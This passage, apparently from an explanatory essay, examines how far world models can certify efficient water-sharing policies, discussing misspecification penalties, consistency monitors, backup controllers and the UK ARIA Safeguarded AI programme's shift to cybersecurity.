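A system can combine a rigorous model of its sensors with a weaker model of the people around it. The paper expresses doubt that a model of human behaviour can be both readable and highly accurate, and notes that such a model would amount to an artificial general intelligence. A model that allows a set of behaviours, like the one in which the farmers may pump any amount, stays readable but predicts less.

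Level 4 still needs data. Physics alone can't determine whether a molecule is toxic, because that depends on facts about human cells, and it can't determine how much silt is in the canals today.

This ranking suits safety better than efficiency. At Level 5, almost no policy would be efficient, because there is nearly always some conceivable world in which another policy is better for everyone. The exceptions depend on what the parties want. For example, if the farmers and the town each want as much as possible of a fixed amount of water, any division that wastes nothing is efficient in every world.

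Level 4 is more promising, because physical limits also apply to untried policies. Suppose the parties value only the water they receive, and the river's inflow limits their combined value to 13. If D really delivers a combined 12, no other policy can improve both parties' values by more than 0.5 each. This holds even for a policy that lines the canals. The proof requires facts about D, which the parties can measure, and one law that covers every other policy. It fails if the parties value harvests instead of water, because a better crop could then raise the total above 13.

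### Can anyone model an open society?

*Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, an essay on the Alignment Forum, argues that strong guarantees about AI in the physical world are out of reach in the near term. One example is the Perseverance rover's 2021 landing on Mars. Engineers used a verification tool to show that bugs in the onboard software would not cause a failure, but nobody proved that the landing would succeed. About half of all Mars missions have failed, and the essay cites an analysis that attributes around 20% of the risk to software. On those figures, perfect software would reduce the failure rate only from 50% to about 40%.

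The essay also argues that the most serious threats are too complex to model. It claims that predicting whether a new virus would harm people would require simulating a human body, which has about 36 trillion cells. In 2022, a leading simulation covered one very simple cell for 20 minutes of simulated time. Gathering the starting data would be just as hard, since a map of one millionth of a human brain took up 1.4 petabytes. For a chatbot that might spread misinformation, the modellers wouldn't know whose minds to include. The speaker in *Formal Verification is Overrated*, a talk published by FAR.AI, similarly estimates that the biology would need about a thousand years of progress.

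A reader's comment on the essay replies that the proposals address narrower questions. To prove that a DNA synthesiser can't make certain listed pathogens, engineers have to model the machine, but they don't have to simulate a body. This is a good answer for many safety claims. For example, proving that the dam never overflows doesn't require a model of what the farmers care about. But an efficiency claim can't be narrowed this way, because it covers everything the parties value under every policy they could choose.

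Dalrymple and colleagues reply that a world model can include uncertainty about itself, so the guarantee becomes weaker when the model is less reliable. This works well for safety claims, but an efficiency guarantee can become very weak. Suppose the engineers add a sixth policy to the reservoir example, known only to be worth between 0 and 10 to each party. With equal weights, D's certificate rises from 0 to 4, since h is now 10 and D still scores 6. The certificate is still valid, but it no longer gives the parties much reason to stop looking for a better policy.

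They next argue that the most worrying AI systems are those that could reliably carry out complicated plans, which suggests that sufficiently accurate models are possible. This argument is less convincing for efficiency, which also depends on the plans that a system rejected.

A model at least makes its assumptions explicit. This helps an efficiency certificate only if someone thinks of an action the model leaves out, as when a party reads the list of actions and notices that lining the canals is missing.

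### Planning for errors near the set

The parties could also take models outside U seriously without treating them all alike. The economists Lars Peter Hansen and Thomas Sargent proposed a way to do this, in which a planner considers every probability distribution but adds a penalty for its distance from the models in the set. Cerreia–Vioglio, Hansen and colleagues (2020), in *Making Decisions under Model Misspecification*, worked out which principles of choice lead to criteria of this kind. In Hansen and Sargent's version, a policy f is worth:

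V(f) = min over p of { E_p[f] + λ · min over q in U of R(p, q) }

Here p is any probability distribution over events such as the weather, and q is a model in U. R(p, q) is the relative entropy, the average under p of the logarithm of p/q. It is zero when p and q are the same and grows as they become more different. The number λ sets the size of the penalty. A planner with a large λ trusts the models, and as λ grows without limit, the criterion approaches the ordinary worst case over U.

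Suppose U contains a single model in which wet and dry years are equally likely. A bold policy gives a party 10 in a wet year and 2 in a dry one, for an average of 6, and a steady policy always gives 5. With λ = 4, the minimum for the bold policy occurs when the chance of a dry year is 0.88. Its expected value there is 2.95 and the penalty is 1.31, so the bold policy is worth 4.26 and the planner chooses the steady one. With λ above about 7.7, the planner chooses the bold one. There is no need to search through every p, because the formula simplifies to:

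V(f) = min over q in U of −λ · ln E_q[ e^(−f/λ) ]

With λ = 4, the planner rejects the bold policy even though it does better under the only model in the set. Cerreia–Vioglio and colleagues prove that, among criteria of this type, only the plain worst case over U always prefers one policy to another when it does better under every model in the set. They call a planner who uses this criterion neutral towards misspecification.

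If the farmers and the town both face these payoffs, the bold policy dominates the steady one in the only model, but both parties would choose the steady one if they had λ = 4. To certify efficiency for such parties, the engineers would have to replace each party's expected value with V, using that party's own λ.

The formula also gives a floor that weakens gradually as the true p moves away from U. Since V is a minimum over every p, the true expected value is at least V minus λ times the true distance from U. If the real chance of a dry year is 0.6, the distance is 0.02, and with λ = 4 the bold policy is guaranteed an expected value of at least 4.18. Its true expected value is 5.2. An ordinary floor over U gives no guarantee in this case.

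The same inequality applies to the difference between two policies. The bold policy beats the steady one by 5 in a wet year and trails it by 3 in a dry one. With λ = 10, its average lead is at least 0.22 − 10 × distance, so it is guaranteed to stay ahead as long as the chance of a dry year is below about 0.60. The exact limit is 0.625. An efficiency certificate could include a margin like this for each rival policy.

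However, relative entropy is infinite if p gives positive probability to an event that has probability zero under q. So if the canal's collapse has probability zero under every model in U, this method leaves it out too. There is also no obvious way to choose λ, and the parties may want different values.

### Watching for a contradiction

Dalrymple and colleagues ask that people be able to audit the relevant parts of a world model or monitor them while the system runs. *Safeguarded AI*, Ammann's May 2026 plan for a British research programme, describes a monitor that checks whether new observations are consistent with the model and reports anomalies that might affect safety.

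For the reservoir, suppose every model in U gives a wet month a chance of 0.5 or less. A monitor can start with a score of 1, multiply it by 1.6 after each wet month and by 0.4 after each dry one, and raise an alarm if it reaches 100. If U contains the truth, the score can't grow on average, and by Ville's inequality, the chance that it ever reaches 100 is at most 1%.

If the true chance of a wet month is 0.8, the alarm comes after about 24 months. If the chance is 0.6, it takes about 19 years, even with the best multipliers, 1.2 and 0.8. The waiting time is roughly ln 100 divided by the relative entropy between the truth and the nearest model in U. A monitor is therefore slowest to detect the small errors that carry the smallest penalties in Hansen and Sargent's criterion. The two methods complement each other, because a cautious λ protects the parties from errors that a monitor would take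 decades to detect.

A monitor observes only the policy that the parties are following, so it would miss an error about C like the one in the silt example. If the monitor raises no alarm, that is evidence that A's floor holds, but it gives little evidence about whether A is efficient.

### Which guarantees lapse, and what to do next

Observations may refute some of the models in U or all of them, and the guarantees respond differently:

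| Guarantee | Some models refuted | Every model refuted |
|---|---|---|
| Floor for each party | holds | lapses |
| Improvement on S in every model | holds | lapses |
| Efficient in every model | holds | lapses |
| Limit on regret or the Pareto gap | holds | lapses |
| Minmax robust efficient | may fail | lapses |
| Floor that weakens with distance | holds | holds, but lower |
| Limit from a physical law | holds | holds if the law is still valid |

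Minmax efficiency may fail earlier because it depends on which worst cases are in the set. If the engineers can rule out M1, A dominates C.

When every model fails, the parties need a policy whose safety doesn't depend on U. Ammann describes a system with a main controller, a run-time monitor and a backup controller, and a single certificate that covers all three. The backup needs weaker assumptions than the main policy, because otherwise whatever refutes the main policy's assumptions may also refute the backup's. For the reservoir, the backup could be a simple rule that keeps the water between 30% and 90% for any inflow the river can physically carry.

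The status quo S is another candidate, because the parties have long experience of it. But if the monitor has detected a change in the climate, the records of S come from the old climate.

The combined certificate must also cover the time before the alarm. If the backup is safe only when it takes over with the water below 80%, the main policy must keep the water below 80% for the 24 months or more that the model may be wrong without anyone knowing.

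False alarms do little harm in this example. Switching from D to S lowers the equally weighted score by 2 in M0 and 3 in M1, so a 1% chance of a false alarm lowers the expected score by at most 0.03. The parties should agree on the test and the backup before they start, since a party doing badly under D would benefit from declaring the models refuted. They should also treat the backup as temporary, because nobody has shown that it is efficient.

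### Where verified world models stand

The £59 million programme launched by the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) is a test of how far these ideas have developed. It originally aimed to show that advanced AI could work under mathematical guarantees in safety-critical domains such as energy grids.

In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple, then the programme's director, wrote that he had cancelled a planned machine-learning phase because AI was improving faster than he had expected. He thought many of the abilities the phase was meant to develop would soon arrive anyway. Ammann, his successor, reports that £18 million moved from that phase into tools for writing and checking formal models and proofs.

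The programme then narrowed its applications. According to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page, a planned second round of projects on physical systems will not go ahead, although the first-round projects will finish. Instead, the agency is spending £22 million on eight cybersecurity projects, which range from containing AI agents to protecting the code on Android phones.

Proofs are easier to apply to software, because people write the rules that a program follows. Ammann points to an earlier American programme whose verified software components withstood sustained attacks by testers on real systems, including a manned helicopter. Such proofs have been slow to scale to larger systems, and the current programme hopes AI can change that.

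ARIA attributes its change of direction to the speed of AI progress and the urgency of cyber threats, so the change doesn't show that the sceptics are right about physical and social models. It does mean the programme will produce less evidence against their view.

Ammann suggests that verification of climate, epidemic and economic models may have to aim for consistency instead of correctness. Consistency is a much weaker goal for parties who want to rely on a certificate, because M0 and M1 are both consistent and both may be wrong about the reservoir.

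The plan also includes research on bargaining methods for groups whose preferences are only partly known, and lists water operations among possible applications. The programme is due to end in late 2027.
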